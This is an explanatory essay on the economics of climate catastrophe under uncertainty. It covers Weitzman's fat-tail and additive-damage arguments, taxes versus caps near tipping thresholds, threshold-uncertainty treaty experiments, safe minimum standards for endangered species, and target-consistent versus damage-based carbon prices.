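Preventing a catastrophe can carry catastrophic risks of its own. Weitzman asks how to compare the tail of climate change with the tails of nuclear power and geoengineering. Burying carbon dioxide also carries a risk, because the gas might escape. If both inaction and the remedy have infinite expected harm, the remedy's net benefit is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

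Suppose that the harm from inaction and the harm from a remedy each exceed x billion dollars with probability 1/x, for any x above 1. If the analyst ignores harms above K billion dollars, the average of the rest is ln K billion dollars. A cutoff of $1 trillion gives an average of $6.9 billion, and a cutoff of $1,000 trillion gives $13.8 billion. The remedy therefore appears to save $6.9 billion if the analyst applies the higher cutoff to inaction and the lower one to the remedy, and to cost that much if the cutoffs are swapped.

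Using the same limit for both options removes this contradiction but makes them look exactly equal. If one option had a thinner tail, it would look better at every sufficiently distant limit, so the analyst could rank the two without a finite average. The analyst would still have to know which tail is thinner, and there may be even less evidence about an untried remedy than about the climate.

### Damage that money cannot offset

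DICE and most similar models treat climate damage as multiplicative. Warming destroys a percentage of output, so richer people can use their extra income to make up for it. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting* (Weitzman 2011) instead uses additive damage, which reduces welfare by the same amount however rich people are. The additive form suits harm to health or the loss of species better than it suits higher food prices or air-conditioning bills.

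With η at 2, the two versions of utility are

multiplicative: U = −(1/C)(1 + aT²)

additive: U = −(1/C + aT²).

The multiplicative and additive forms are the same at today's consumption of 1, apart from a constant. Weitzman chooses a so that 2°C of warming today would be as bad as losing 2 per cent of consumption. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, people will be about 20 times as rich in 150 years. With no discounting of future welfare, society would give up 0.4 per cent of today's consumption to avoid 4°C of warming at that date if damage is multiplicative, and 7.5 per cent if it is additive. The calculation involves no uncertainty, so the choice between the two forms can greatly affect a carbon tax even without a fat tail.

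The choice matters more when the tail is fat. Climate sensitivity depends on feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warming puts into the air. If f is the total strength of these feedbacks, climate sensitivity is

S = 1.2/(1 − f).

A small change in f has a large effect on S when f is close to 1. If the probability density of f falls linearly to zero as f approaches 1, the probability that S exceeds a high level is proportional to the inverse square of that level, and the average of S² is infinite.

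Temperatures at any particular date still have a finite variance because the oceans take a long time to warm, but the variance grows over the centuries. Economic growth makes these distant harms count for less and less if damage is multiplicative, but if it is additive, only the discounting of future welfare does so. Weitzman shows that this discounting may not be enough, because the expected total loss is infinite if the right discount rate for welfare is uncertain and could be close to zero.

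This infinity arises even if consumption stays well above zero, so Pindyck's limit on marginal utility would not remove it. A limit on the harm from warming itself would, but the analyst would again have to choose the limit without evidence. Weitzman does not insist that damage is additive, but he points out that the two versions are similar at low levels of warming and consumption, where the evidence is, and differ greatly at high levels.

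### Better estimates of climate sensitivity

From the 22 studies of climate sensitivity that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change cited in 2007, Weitzman inferred a 5 per cent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C. After allowing for carbon dioxide and methane escaping from warmer soils and the seabed, he put the chance of more than 10°C at 5 per cent and the chance of more than 20°C at 1 per cent. He called these last two figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". The evidence on climate sensitivity has improved since 2009.

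Nordhaus objected that Weitzman had averaged the studies' upper limits instead of combining their evidence. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, the combined estimate should be almost as precise as the larger study's. Weitzman acknowledged that combining independent studies would make the tail thinner, but noted that climate models may share the same omissions, such as ice sheets and methane.

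Wagner and Zeckhauser write in *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty* that for more than 35 years, scientists could not narrow the likely range of climate sensitivity much from 1.5 to 4.5°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C, with a very likely range of 2 to 5°C.

The new range makes extreme warming less likely but does not determine the shape of the tail. If the median is 3°C and the chance of more than 5°C is 5 per cent, a power law gives a 0.2 per cent chance of more than 10°C, compared with 1.4 per cent in Weitzman's earlier example. A normal distribution gives about 4 in a billion. The range also leaves out some slow feedbacks, including the melting of large ice sheets, which could add to the warming over centuries.

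Even if climate sensitivity were known exactly, the tail of damages would remain uncertain, because future emissions and the harm done by a given temperature would still be unknown. At 10°C of warming, DICE's curve implies a loss of 19 per cent of output, whereas Pindyck's implies a loss of 91 per cent of consumption. Weitzman points out that Nordhaus never intended the DICE curve for such high temperatures. Weitzman also cites a heat-stress study that found that 11 to 12°C of warming would expose more than half of today's population, where they now live, to potentially lethal heat at least once a year.

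## Choosing between a price and a quantity limit near a threshold

Even when nobody can estimate the damage reliably, a regulator needs the same information to set a legal limit as to set a tax, because the right level of each is where marginal benefit equals marginal damage. According to the textbook chapter *Uncertainty and the choice of policy instruments* (2012), most economists regarded taxes and tradable permits as virtually equivalent until several papers in the 1970s showed that they differ under uncertainty. One of these, Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), found that when the regulator is unsure what it costs to cut back, the better choice depends on whether the marginal damage or the marginal cost of cutting back changes faster with the quantity.

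### Weitzman's formula

A producer who cuts an activity by one unit loses the benefit of that unit, so the marginal benefit is also the marginal abatement cost. If this cost turns out higher than the regulator expected, a tax still fixes what producers pay for the last unit, but the quantity is higher than planned. A cap keeps the quantity at the planned level, but the last cut costs more than expected.

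Let c be the slope of the marginal abatement cost, b the slope of marginal damage, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about the marginal abatement cost. The expected advantage of the tax over the cap is

σ²(c − b) / (2c²).

The tax is better if c is larger than b, and the cap is better if b is larger.

To derive this, suppose that the marginal benefit is higher than expected by θ. Producers expand by θ/c under a tax and not at all under a cap. The best expansion is θ/(b + c), because marginal damage also rises as the quantity grows. The loss from being x units away from the best quantity is (b + c)x²/2. The cap's quantity is too low by θ/(b + c), and the tax's is too high by θ/c − θ/(b + c). Subtracting the tax's loss from the cap's gives θ²(c − b)/(2c²), and averaging this over all possible errors gives the formula.

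In the earlier example with a tax of 30 or a cap of 70, suppose the whole marginal benefit curve, 100 − q, is equally likely to shift up or down by 20. Then c is 1 and σ² is 400. Each unit does 30 of damage, so b is 0 and the tax is better than the cap by 200.

Now suppose that the first 50 units do no damage and that marginal damage then rises by 1.5 with each further unit. Marginal damage is again 30 at a quantity of 70, so the regulator would choose the same tax or cap. But b is now 1.5, so the cap is better by 100. The table shows what happens if the marginal benefit is 20 higher than expected. The losses are the same if it is 20 lower.

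| Marginal damage | Best quantity | Quantity under the tax | Loss from the tax | Quantity under the cap | Loss from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 90 | 90 | 0 | 70 | 200 |
| Steep | 78 | 90 | 180 | 70 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the damage does not appear in the formula because it is equally harmful under both policies. The exception is when abatement costs and damage tend to be high together. On a hot, still day, for example, it may be harder for power stations to cut output, and their smoke may also do more harm. Under a tax they would pollute more on those days, so Weitzman concludes that this kind of correlation favours the cap.

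For a given c, the tax's advantage over the cap is at most σ²/(2c), but the cap's advantage grows without limit as b rises. Weitzman illustrates this with an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes would be inefficient, but offering a price per flight might bring in too few planes, which would be a disaster.

### Known and unknown thresholds

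Marginal damage is steepest at a known threshold. Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, explains that this seems to favor a cap because avoiding the catastrophe is worth a great deal, while small changes on either side of the threshold hardly matter.

Suppose the abattoir causes damage of 100 if its output exceeds 12, and the regulator knows only that the abattoir's marginal benefit is equally likely to be 22 − q or 18 − q, where q is output. A tax of 8 leads to an output of 14 or 10, so there is an even chance of damage. A tax of 10 keeps output from exceeding 12, but the abattoir then produces only 8 when its marginal benefit is low. A cap of 12 also prevents the damage, and it allows an output of 12 in both cases.

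| Location of the threshold | Best tax | Expected net benefit | Best cap | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 12 | 10 | 152 | 12 | 168 |
| Between 11 and 13 | 11 | 141.5 | 11 | 159.5 |
| Between 0 and 20 | 5 | 114.5 | 15 | 112.5 |

When the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20, expected marginal damage is flat at 5 a unit, and the tax is slightly better. The argument for a cap therefore depends on knowing fairly well where the threshold is. If the regulator thinks some levels are much more likely than others, expected marginal damage rises as output approaches them, and the cap regains some of its advantage.

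At a known threshold, b is infinite, so the formula implies that the tax is infinitely worse than the cap. But in the example, the best tax is worse by only 16. Weitzman derived the formula as an approximation for smooth curves close to the planned quantity and for small errors about costs. It also compares a tax and a cap that aim at the same expected quantity, so it leaves out the safety margin that a regulator can add by raising the tax. It can't show which of several local optima is best, either.

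### Pollutants that accumulate

When a pollutant accumulates, one year's emissions are usually a small part of the stock. If they add 1 per cent to it, a tax that misses its intended quantity by a tenth changes the stock by only 0.1 per cent. Marginal damage therefore varies little with any one year's emissions, which favours a tax. Newell and Pizer (2000), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, calculated that for greenhouse gases a tax would bring several times the expected net benefit of a quantity limit.

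Karp and Traeger, in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, agree that marginal damage is nearly flat but dispute that this favours a tax. An invention that makes emissions cheaper to cut today will also reduce emissions in later years, so the future stock will be smaller and a tonne emitted today will do less harm. Abatement costs and marginal damage therefore fall together, and this correlation favours a quota. Karp and Traeger find that quotas can be better than taxes for plausible parameter values.

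The argument for a tax also weakens as the stock approaches a threshold. Suppose a lake can hold 1,000 tonnes of a permanent pollutant before it tips. The tax is meant to limit emissions to 10 tonnes a year but may miss by 1 tonne, and the government reviews the rate every five years, so the error can reach 5 tonnes before it is corrected. An extra 5 tonnes hardly matters when the lake holds 500 tonnes, because a higher tax later can make up for it, but it would use up half of the remaining room when the lake holds 990.

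A tax can therefore be the main control while the stock is far below the threshold, but a limit on total further emissions has to replace it while the factories still have time to wind down. Some systems always have a small margin below the threshold. In the shallow lake, the flip point was only 2 per cent above the best loading, so a tax that let loading exceed the best level by slightly more than that could flip the lake.

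### Combining a price with a limit

Weitzman considered only a single tax and a single cap because they are simple and common, though he saw no good theoretical reason for limiting the choice to these two. A tax rate that rises with the total quantity would follow the damage more closely. *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change* (2010) recommends such a tax, or permits that have the same effect, when expected marginal damage rises nonlinearly.

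Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed a cap with a price floor and a price ceiling. The government issues a fixed number of permits. It pays polluters a set amount for each permit they leave unused, so the permit price cannot fall below that amount. It also lets them pay a higher charge to pollute without a permit, so the permit price cannot rise above that charge. The scheme works like a cap when the permit price is between these two limits and like a tax when the price reaches either one.

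In the steep example above, the regulator could issue 70 permits with a floor of 18 and a ceiling of 42. If the marginal benefit is 20 higher than expected, producers pay the ceiling price for 8 extra units and stop at 78. If it is 20 lower, they leave 8 permits unused and stop at 62. Each quantity is the best possible in its case, so the scheme avoids the losses from both the tax and the cap.

A price ceiling defeats the purpose of a cap that guards against a catastrophe. Suppose the abattoir has a cap of 12, just at the threshold, but can buy permission to exceed it at 9 a unit. If its marginal benefit is 22 − q, another unit is worth more than 9, so it expands to 13. The extra unit brings it a benefit of 9.5 and causes damage of 100. The ceiling takes effect only when abatement is expensive, which is also when polluters most want to exceed the limit. A price floor does not have this danger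 because it can only reduce the quantity.

The regulator can still soften price rises by issuing 10 permits and holding the other 2 in reserve for sale at a set price. Once the reserve is gone, the price must rise as far as needed to keep output at 12.

Another hybrid is a tax that rises automatically when polluters miss a quantity target. Suppose the target is 70 a year, the marginal benefit turns out to be 120 − q, and the tax starts at 30. The first year's quantity is 90. If the tax rises each year by 0.5 for every unit above the target, the quantity falls to 80, then 75, and gradually approaches 70. Polluters exceed the target by 40 units in total. This may be acceptable for a pollutant that accumulates slowly and is still far from its threshold, but it doesn't protect against a catastrophe that a single year at 90 is enough to cause.

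*Smart Cap* (Karp and Traeger, 2025) proposes a cap that adjusts to the market price of permits. The price reflects what firms know about their own costs, so the regulator does not have to estimate them. Near a catastrophic threshold, such a cap would need a fixed maximum, because a high permit price could otherwise raise the cap past the threshold, just as a price ceiling can let emissions cross it.

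### Agreeing on a limit

A cap on a global pollutant needs an agreement among governments, and uncertainty about the threshold can undermine that agreement. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) shows that a known threshold can make cooperation serve each country's own interest. If all the others do their part, a country that falls short causes the catastrophe and suffers from it. A treaty then only has to assure each country that the others will act. If the threshold is uncertain, a small shortfall makes the catastrophe only slightly more likely, and other countries bear most of the expected loss. In Barrett's model, it makes little difference whether the probability distribution has a thin or a fat tail, or whether the size of the loss is uncertain.

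In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05, but each member lost €15 if the group's total fell short of a threshold. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and announced what they would give, though neither was binding.

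When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. All ten reached it when the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the average group contributed only 77. When both the threshold and the size of the loss were uncertain, the average was 80. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 were certain to suffer a loss, and the other four had at least an 80 per cent chance of one.

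The payoffs explain the difference. If a group is about to contribute exactly 150 chips and the threshold is 150, a student who holds back a €1 chip loses €15. If the group is about to contribute 200 and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, holding back one chip raises the probability of the loss by one percentage point. The student keeps €1 and gives up an expected 15 cents, plus 5 cents from the ordinary return on the chip, so holding back is profitable. The expected cost to the whole group is €2, so the uncertain threshold has become an ordinary externality.

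By the same arithmetic, students should cooperate only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five ranges, with ten groups for each.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
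|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down close to where the theory predicted, which suggests that better science would help only if it located the threshold very precisely. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this in a ten-round game in which some groups learned halfway through that the range of possible thresholds had narrowed. The average threshold was always $120. Nine of ten groups raised that much when they knew the threshold from the start, but only three of ten did when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. With a warning that narrowed the range to $84–156, only four groups did. Seven did when the warning narrowed it to $108–132, although with so few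 groups this improvement could be due to chance.

Even when people know where a threshold is, they may not stay on the safe side of it if doing so is expensive. Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports a larger experiment, in which 750 people were divided into groups of five, with 200 tokens per group. All 25 groups with a known threshold of 100 tokens reached it, but only 64 per cent of groups did when it was 150. When groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, 28 per cent contributed at least 150. Uncertainty did less harm when the range was 50 to 150, with 80 per cent of groups still contributing at least 100.

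These experiments use small sums and players with equal resources, so they cannot show how precisely governments would need to know a real threshold. They also give no reason to prefer taxes to caps. A government that can enforce a cap at home does not need polluters to cut emissions voluntarily, and countries would face the same temptation to free-ride under a treaty that required them all to tax emissions. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties, such as trade restrictions, against countries that stay out of an agreement.

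Climate agreements may become harder to sustain as the danger grows. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2026) simulates twelve regions that can join or leave a coalition to cut emissions. Tipping becomes possible above 2°C of warming and doubles the damage from climate change. The coalition shrinks as the temperature rises. India leaves around 2046, when the world reaches 2°C, and a group of other Asian countries leaves after tipping occurs in 2060. The threat of tipping gives the coalition a reason to cut emissions further, but it also gives regions more reason to stay outside and benefit from those cuts. The second effect is stronger in the simulation, so the threat raises total emissions.

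The model compares two ways of keeping the coalition together, benefits for members (such as shared technology and lower tariffs) and sanctions on outsiders. The benefits leave the regions better off in total, while the sanctions reduce emissions more. To keep every region in, both have to become stronger as the temperature rises, with sudden increases when tipping becomes possible and again when it happens.

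## Safety limits first: safe minimum standards and prices derived from a target

In climate negotiations, governments usually bargain over a limit on warming rather than an estimate of marginal damage. Economists developed a rule for choosing such limits long before the first climate treaty. It was meant for plants and animals close to extinction, whose future value nobody can estimate.

### The safe minimum standard

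A safe minimum standard requires keeping a resource or system above a safe level unless the cost of doing so is intolerable. The economist Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed it in 1952 for renewable resources, including wildlife. Such resources have a critical zone, a range of low stocks in which further losses may be irreversible, and the standard is to keep stocks above it. A species enters this zone when so few animals survive, or so little habitat remains, that its future is in doubt.

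Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, applied the rule to the California condor when only about 50 were left. Their last major nesting area looked promising for oil, and drilling there would almost certainly have wiped them out. Bishop estimated that protecting the condor meant giving up about $3 million a year, most of it from oil.

The value of the condor to later generations was much harder to estimate, because nobody can tell in advance which species will matter. Several American states had paid bounties for horseshoe crabs, for example, before researchers began using the animals to detect bacterial toxins. Any extinction therefore risks losing something that would have become valuable. Bishop thought $3 million a year, perhaps 1 per cent of what Americans spent on chewing gum, was a small price for avoiding that risk.

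### The minimax argument

Ciriacy-Wantrup defended the standard with the minimax rule from game theory. Under this rule, the decision-maker treats nature as an opponent and chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The rule doesn't require probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody knows them.

Suppose a rare plant contains the cure for a disease that may appear. Preserving the plant costs 10 whether or not the disease appears. Letting it die out costs nothing if the disease never appears, but 100 if it does. Under the minimax rule, society should therefore preserve the plant, and the same holds for any preservation cost below 100.

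In 1991, Ready and Bishop showed in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard* that an equally plausible game gives the opposite answer. To illustrate this with the same numbers, suppose now that the disease is certain to come, but nobody knows whether the plant contains a cure.

| What is uncertain | Outcome | Loss with the plant preserved | Loss with the plant extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
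| Whether the disease comes | It comes | 10 | 100 |
| | It does not come | 10 | 0 |
| Whether the plant contains a cure | It does | 10 | 100 |
| | It does not | 110 | 100 |

In the second game, the worst outcome is to pay for the plant and suffer the disease anyway, so the minimax choice is to let the plant die out, even if preserving it would cost almost nothing. Real species fit both games, because people don't know which diseases will come or which plants will help. Ready and Bishop concluded that game theory cannot justify the standard.

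Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations*, disagreed and argued that game theory can consistently justify the safe minimum standard. One way to reconcile the two games is to minimise the largest possible regret, the difference between the actual loss and the smallest loss society could have achieved in the same circumstances. In both games, the largest regret is 10 if society preserves the plant and 90 if it lets the plant die out. More generally, if preservation costs C and the disease would cost L, the largest regrets are C and L − C, so society should preserve the plant if C is less than half of L.

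This removes the contradiction but still requires a figure for the largest possible loss. Bishop had already pointed out in 1977 that both the possible outcomes and their probabilities are unknown. Bishop also found strict minimax too cautious. If extinction could cost at most $300 million, the rule would require society to spend $299,999,999 to prevent it, however unlikely that loss was. People don't follow such a rule when they drive cars or start businesses.

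Bishop therefore resorted to a comparison with house insurance. Most owners insure against fire without calculating the odds, because the premium is small compared with what they could lose. If the premium became unaffordable, they would accept the risk.

### When a cost becomes intolerable

The insurance comparison works best when protection is cheap. Ciriacy-Wantrup expected protection to be cheap usually, if human activity was the threat and people acted before the situation became desperate. A species can survive below its original numbers as long as enough animals and habitat remain.

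The safe minimum standard has no formula for deciding how much cost is acceptable when protection is expensive. *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (Bishop, 1978) treats this as a question of fairness between generations, because people today bear the cost of protection while their descendants bear the risk of extinction. An economist can put the cost in perspective, as Bishop did with chewing gum, but society has to decide how much to give up.

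Looking at one species at a time can also make the total cost seem smaller than it is. In 1977 the federal government listed 188 American mammals, birds and reptiles as threatened. If each had cost as much to protect as the condor, the total would have been $564 million a year. Bishop acknowledged the problem but thought the condor was an unusual case.

Critics also call the standard inconsistent because it would have society rely on cost-benefit analysis for ordinary decisions but abandon it near a limit. Farmer and Randall (1998), in *The Rationality of a Safe Minimum Standard*, answer that a measure of social welfare may leave out things that matter morally, and that many moral positions support a switch to safety when the loss would be irreversible. They treat intolerable cost as the point where society abandons the standard.

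This is a reasonable defence of having a limit, but society still has to compare costs with benefits. A society that will pay $3 million a year for the condor but not $30 million has put bounds on what it thinks the condor is worth. The standard mainly lets people set those bounds by considering what they can afford to give up, which they know fairly well, instead of estimating a loss they know almost nothing about.

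### Precaution and cost-benefit analysis

A strong precautionary principle prohibits an activity until someone proves it safe, whatever the prohibition costs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that the principle offers no guidance because it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing.

Bishop cites the economist Allen Kneese, who argued against the widespread use of nuclear power because of its long-lived waste and thought the extra cost of using coal was too small to justify the nuclear risk. But coal adds carbon dioxide to the air, and a strong precautionary principle would forbid that as well. A safe minimum standard avoids this deadlock if the alternative to a dangerous activity merely costs money, but it gives no clear answer if the alternative, like coal, carries its own risk of irreversible harm.

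Cost-benefit analysis can also allow for irreversibility, and sometimes leads to the same decision. An analyst may add an option value, a premium for avoiding risk, and a quasi-option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Only the quasi-option value is still positive for people who do not mind risk.

Suppose developing a valley is worth 20 now or 18 next year, and would destroy a species that is equally likely to be worth 30 or nothing. If researchers will discover the species' value next year, society can wait, then keep the species if it is worth 30 or develop the valley for 18 if it is worth nothing. Waiting is worth 24 on average, so it is better than developing now, even though the species has an average value of only 15. Without the research, the best result after waiting would be 18. The quasi-option value is the difference between 24 and 18, which is 6.

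John Krutilla and Anthony Fisher recommended counting the measurable benefits of preservation first, then giving preservation the benefit of the doubt if the unmeasured benefits might be large enough to justify it. To compare this with the safe minimum standard, Bishop supposes that the condor's measurable benefits reduce the net cost of saving it to $1 million a year. A cost-benefit analyst has to judge whether the unmeasured benefits are worth at least that much. Under the safe minimum standard, society preserves the condor unless it finds $1 million too much to pay. The two approaches will often agree when the cost is this small, but they are more likely to differ when it is large, because the analyst must then defend a large figure for benefits that nobody can measure.

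### From a limit to a price

A government that has chosen a limit can still use a price to meet it at least cost, as Baumol and Oates proposed for water quality in 1971. The price that does this, called the target-consistent price, equals the marginal cost of the last reduction needed.

For carbon dioxide, a limit on warming is roughly a limit on total emissions over time, or a carbon budget. The government therefore has to decide when to make the reductions as well as how large they should be. Suppose that emissions must fall by a total of R over two periods, with reductions of a₁ and a₂ and costs of C₁ and C₂. If r is the interest rate between the periods, the least-cost plan minimises

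C₁(a₁) + C₂(a₂)/(1 + r), where a₁ + a₂ = R.

Moving one unit of reduction from the second period to the first adds C₁′ to the cost now and saves C₂′/(1 + r) in today's money. At the cheapest plan, these must be equal. Since polluters cut until their marginal cost equals the price,

p₂ = (1 + r)p₁.

The price of carbon should therefore rise at the interest rate. If it rose faster, society could save money by cutting more emissions now, and if it rose more slowly, by cutting more later.

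For example, suppose the world would emit 100 billion tonnes in each of two periods 20 years apart, but its total budget is 110 billion tonnes, so it must cut 90 billion. The marginal cost in each period is $3 a tonne for every billion tonnes cut. At an interest rate of about 3.5 per cent a year, money roughly doubles in 20 years, so the price in the cheapest plan must double too. That plan is to cut 30 billion tonnes at a price of $90 a tonne and then 60 billion at $180. In today's money, it costs $4.05 trillion, compared with $4.56 trillion for cutting 45 billion tonnes in each period.

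Real targets often set a year for reaching net-zero emissions, when removals balance any remaining emissions, instead of a total emissions budget. Kaufman, Barron and colleagues (2020) propose a procedure for such targets in *A Near-Term to Net Zero Alternative to the Social Cost of Carbon*. The government chooses a net-zero year and a path of emissions leading to it. Modellers then estimate the price that would keep emissions on that path for about ten years, given the government's other policies. The government repeats the exercise periodically, so it never has to rely on a forecast of technology costs in 2050.

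The accompanying summary, Kaufman, Barron and colleagues (2020), *Net Zero Carbon Prices*, gives US carbon prices for 2025 of $32, $52 or $93 a tonne, for net zero in 2060, 2050 or 2040 respectively. The prices roughly double by 2030, a rise of about 15 per cent a year. They rise much faster than any normal interest rate because the illustrative emissions path is a straight line down to zero. If only total emissions mattered, the two-period argument suggests the country could save money by cutting more in the 2020s and less later.

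### How the two prices respond to news

A target-consistent price depends on the limit and the cost of reducing emissions, whereas a damage-based price depends on the harm. Revising an estimate shows the difference most clearly. If, in the example, the damage from a tonne emitted in the first period is also $90, however much the world emits, both methods give the same price and the same reduction.

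| New information | Target-consistent price | Reduction | Damage-based price | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $90 | 30 billion tonnes | $90 | 30 billion tonnes |
| Damage is twice as high | $90 | 30 billion tonnes | $180 | 60 billion tonnes |
| Reductions cost half as much in both periods | $45 | 30 billion tonnes | $90 | 60 billion tonnes |

The target-consistent price does not change when estimates of damage rise, unless someone changes the target. When technology for cutting emissions gets cheaper, the price falls, and the world saves money but emits as much as before. With a damage-based price, the world would use the cheaper technology to cut more. Leaving emissions unchanged is sensible if the target marks a real threshold, because extra reductions beyond it are worth little. But if damage rises steadily with warming, governments that rarely revise their targets miss worthwhile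 reductions.

Both prices are very uncertain. Kaufman and colleagues report estimates of the social cost of carbon from below $0 to more than $2,000 a tonne. They also cite a range of $135 to $6,050 for the 2030 price that would limit warming to 1.5°C, and one of $15 to $220 for 2°C. Much of the variation in target-consistent prices comes from technologies that barely exist. According to Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021), many models can reach 1.5°C only by assuming that power stations around the world will burn plants and bury the carbon dioxide.

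Kaufman and colleagues estimate 2030 prices of $77 to $124 for net zero by 2050, a much narrower range. They avoid the most speculative technologies by looking only ten years ahead, but they take the net-zero year as given. Moving that year from 2060 to 2040 nearly triples their price for 2025.

### Official carbon values

Britain has used a target-consistent price to assess climate policies since 2009. The price for a tonne emitted in 2030 was £70 in the first set of values and £280 in the government's 2021 set, before any adjustment for inflation. Between the two, Parliament tightened the target for 2050 from an 80 per cent cut to net zero. Aldy and colleagues point out that the original prices were low partly because officials assumed that Britain could buy reductions from other countries after 2030. The 2021 values rise by only about 1.5 per cent a year, to £378 in 2050, so they do not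 follow the simple interest-rate rule.

In France, a commission led by the economist Alain Quinet recommended €100 a tonne for 2030 in its first report, in 2009. Its second report, in 2019, was based on net zero by 2050 and raised the 2030 figure to €250, with €500 for 2040 and €775 for 2050. The increase from 2040 to 2050 is about 4.5 per cent a year, close to what the rule would suggest.

Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz led an international commission that recommended a carbon price of $50 to $100 a tonne by 2030 to meet the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. The commission assumed that governments would also adopt other climate policies, and it did not insist on one price for all places and uses (Stiglitz 2019). After governments tightened their targets, Stern, Stiglitz and colleagues (2022) wrote in *A Social Cost of Carbon Consistent with a Net-Zero Climate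 Goal* that $100 should be the minimum.

The United States has based its official figures for the cost of carbon emissions on the damage they cause. Federal agencies used these figures in 60 regulatory analyses between 2008 and 2019, according to Aldy and colleagues. The Obama administration's figure for a tonne emitted in 2030 was about $60 in 2018 dollars. The first Trump administration reduced this to $8 by leaving out harm to other countries. In December 2023, the EPA raised the figure for a tonne emitted in 2020 to $190.

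By the start of 2026, that $190 estimate had no official role in most federal decisions. An executive order in January 2025 disbanded the working group that had produced the government-wide figures, as an earlier order had done in March 2017, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide*. In guidance issued in May 2025, the White House told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a statute plainly required it.

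### The case for targets and the case for damages

Stern and Stiglitz (2021), in *The Social Cost of Carbon, Risk, Distribution, Market Failures*, accept that the two prices would be equal under some conditions if models represented the economy and the climate correctly, but argue that actual models come nowhere near doing so. In DICE, for example, 6°C of warming reduces output by only 10 to 12 per cent and leaves the growth rate unchanged. With growth of 1.5 per cent a year, output would still almost quadruple in a century. Yet that much warming would probably submerge some inhabited regions and make others too hot to live in.

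Stern and Stiglitz also object to treating emissions as the economy's only market failure. Power grids need coordination, and inventors of clean technology do not receive all the benefits of their inventions. A tax equal to marginal damage would not correct these problems, so they prefer to choose a temperature limit and compare combinations of policies for meeting it.

Aldy and colleagues reply that a target-consistent price measures only the cost of cutting emissions, not the benefits. Using it to measure benefits would be circular, because a regulation would appear worthwhile merely for contributing to a target that nobody had tested. They add that American agencies must often by law compare benefits with costs, and that a federal court has required regulators to count the benefits of lower emissions in fuel-economy rules.

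Stern and colleagues suggest that the legal problem can be solved, because governments weighed benefits and costs, at least implicitly, when they chose the target. If courts rejected this argument, analysts could run a damage model with a ceiling on greenhouse gas concentrations. The price would then include ordinary marginal damage plus a charge high enough to keep concentrations below the ceiling.

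Another dispute is whether a price based on a target or one based on damages would better survive changes of government. Aldy and colleagues warn that a target-based price can change with every election, and that the first Trump administration, which had no target, would have had a price of zero. They expected a damage-based figure to last longer because it rests on science, and noted that the low Trump-era estimates never gained wider support. But that administration cut the official figure from $60 to $8, and the second has largely stopped using one. Britain's target-based price has survived several changes of government, though its target is legally binding. The evidence so far suggests that a carbon price's survival depends more on its legal status than on how it is calculated.

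Aldy and colleagues make a stronger point about cooperation. The social cost of carbon includes harm in every country, so if every government used it, they would cut emissions wherever that was cheapest. National targets may produce a price of $50 in one country and $200 in another, and the same total reduction could then cost less if more of it happened in the first country. But governments would have to agree to count foreign harm, and the United States has repeatedly changed its policy on that.

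In 2021, Stern and Stiglitz complained that damage-based prices were far too low to meet the Paris targets. Two years later, EPA's damage-based estimate of $190 was almost twice the top of their commission's range. Neither method, therefore, always gives the higher price.

### The judgement inside a target

A limit on emissions implies a judgement about how much damage they do, even when nobody has estimated it. In the two-period example, meeting a budget of 130 billion tonnes would cost $2.45 trillion, and meeting a budget of 110 billion would cost $4.05 trillion. A government that chooses the smaller budget pays an extra $1.6 trillion to avoid 20 billion tonnes, an average of $80 a tonne. Unless it has another reason for the choice, it must believe that those tonnes would do at least that much damage.

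This supports the charge that setting a target involves a hidden judgement about damage. But that judgement can be much rougher than the one a Pigouvian tax requires. The government only has to believe that the harm exceeds $80 a tonne, without deciding whether it is $100 or $1,000. Publishing the cost per tonne of a stricter and a looser target would let voters see the judgement and disagree with it.

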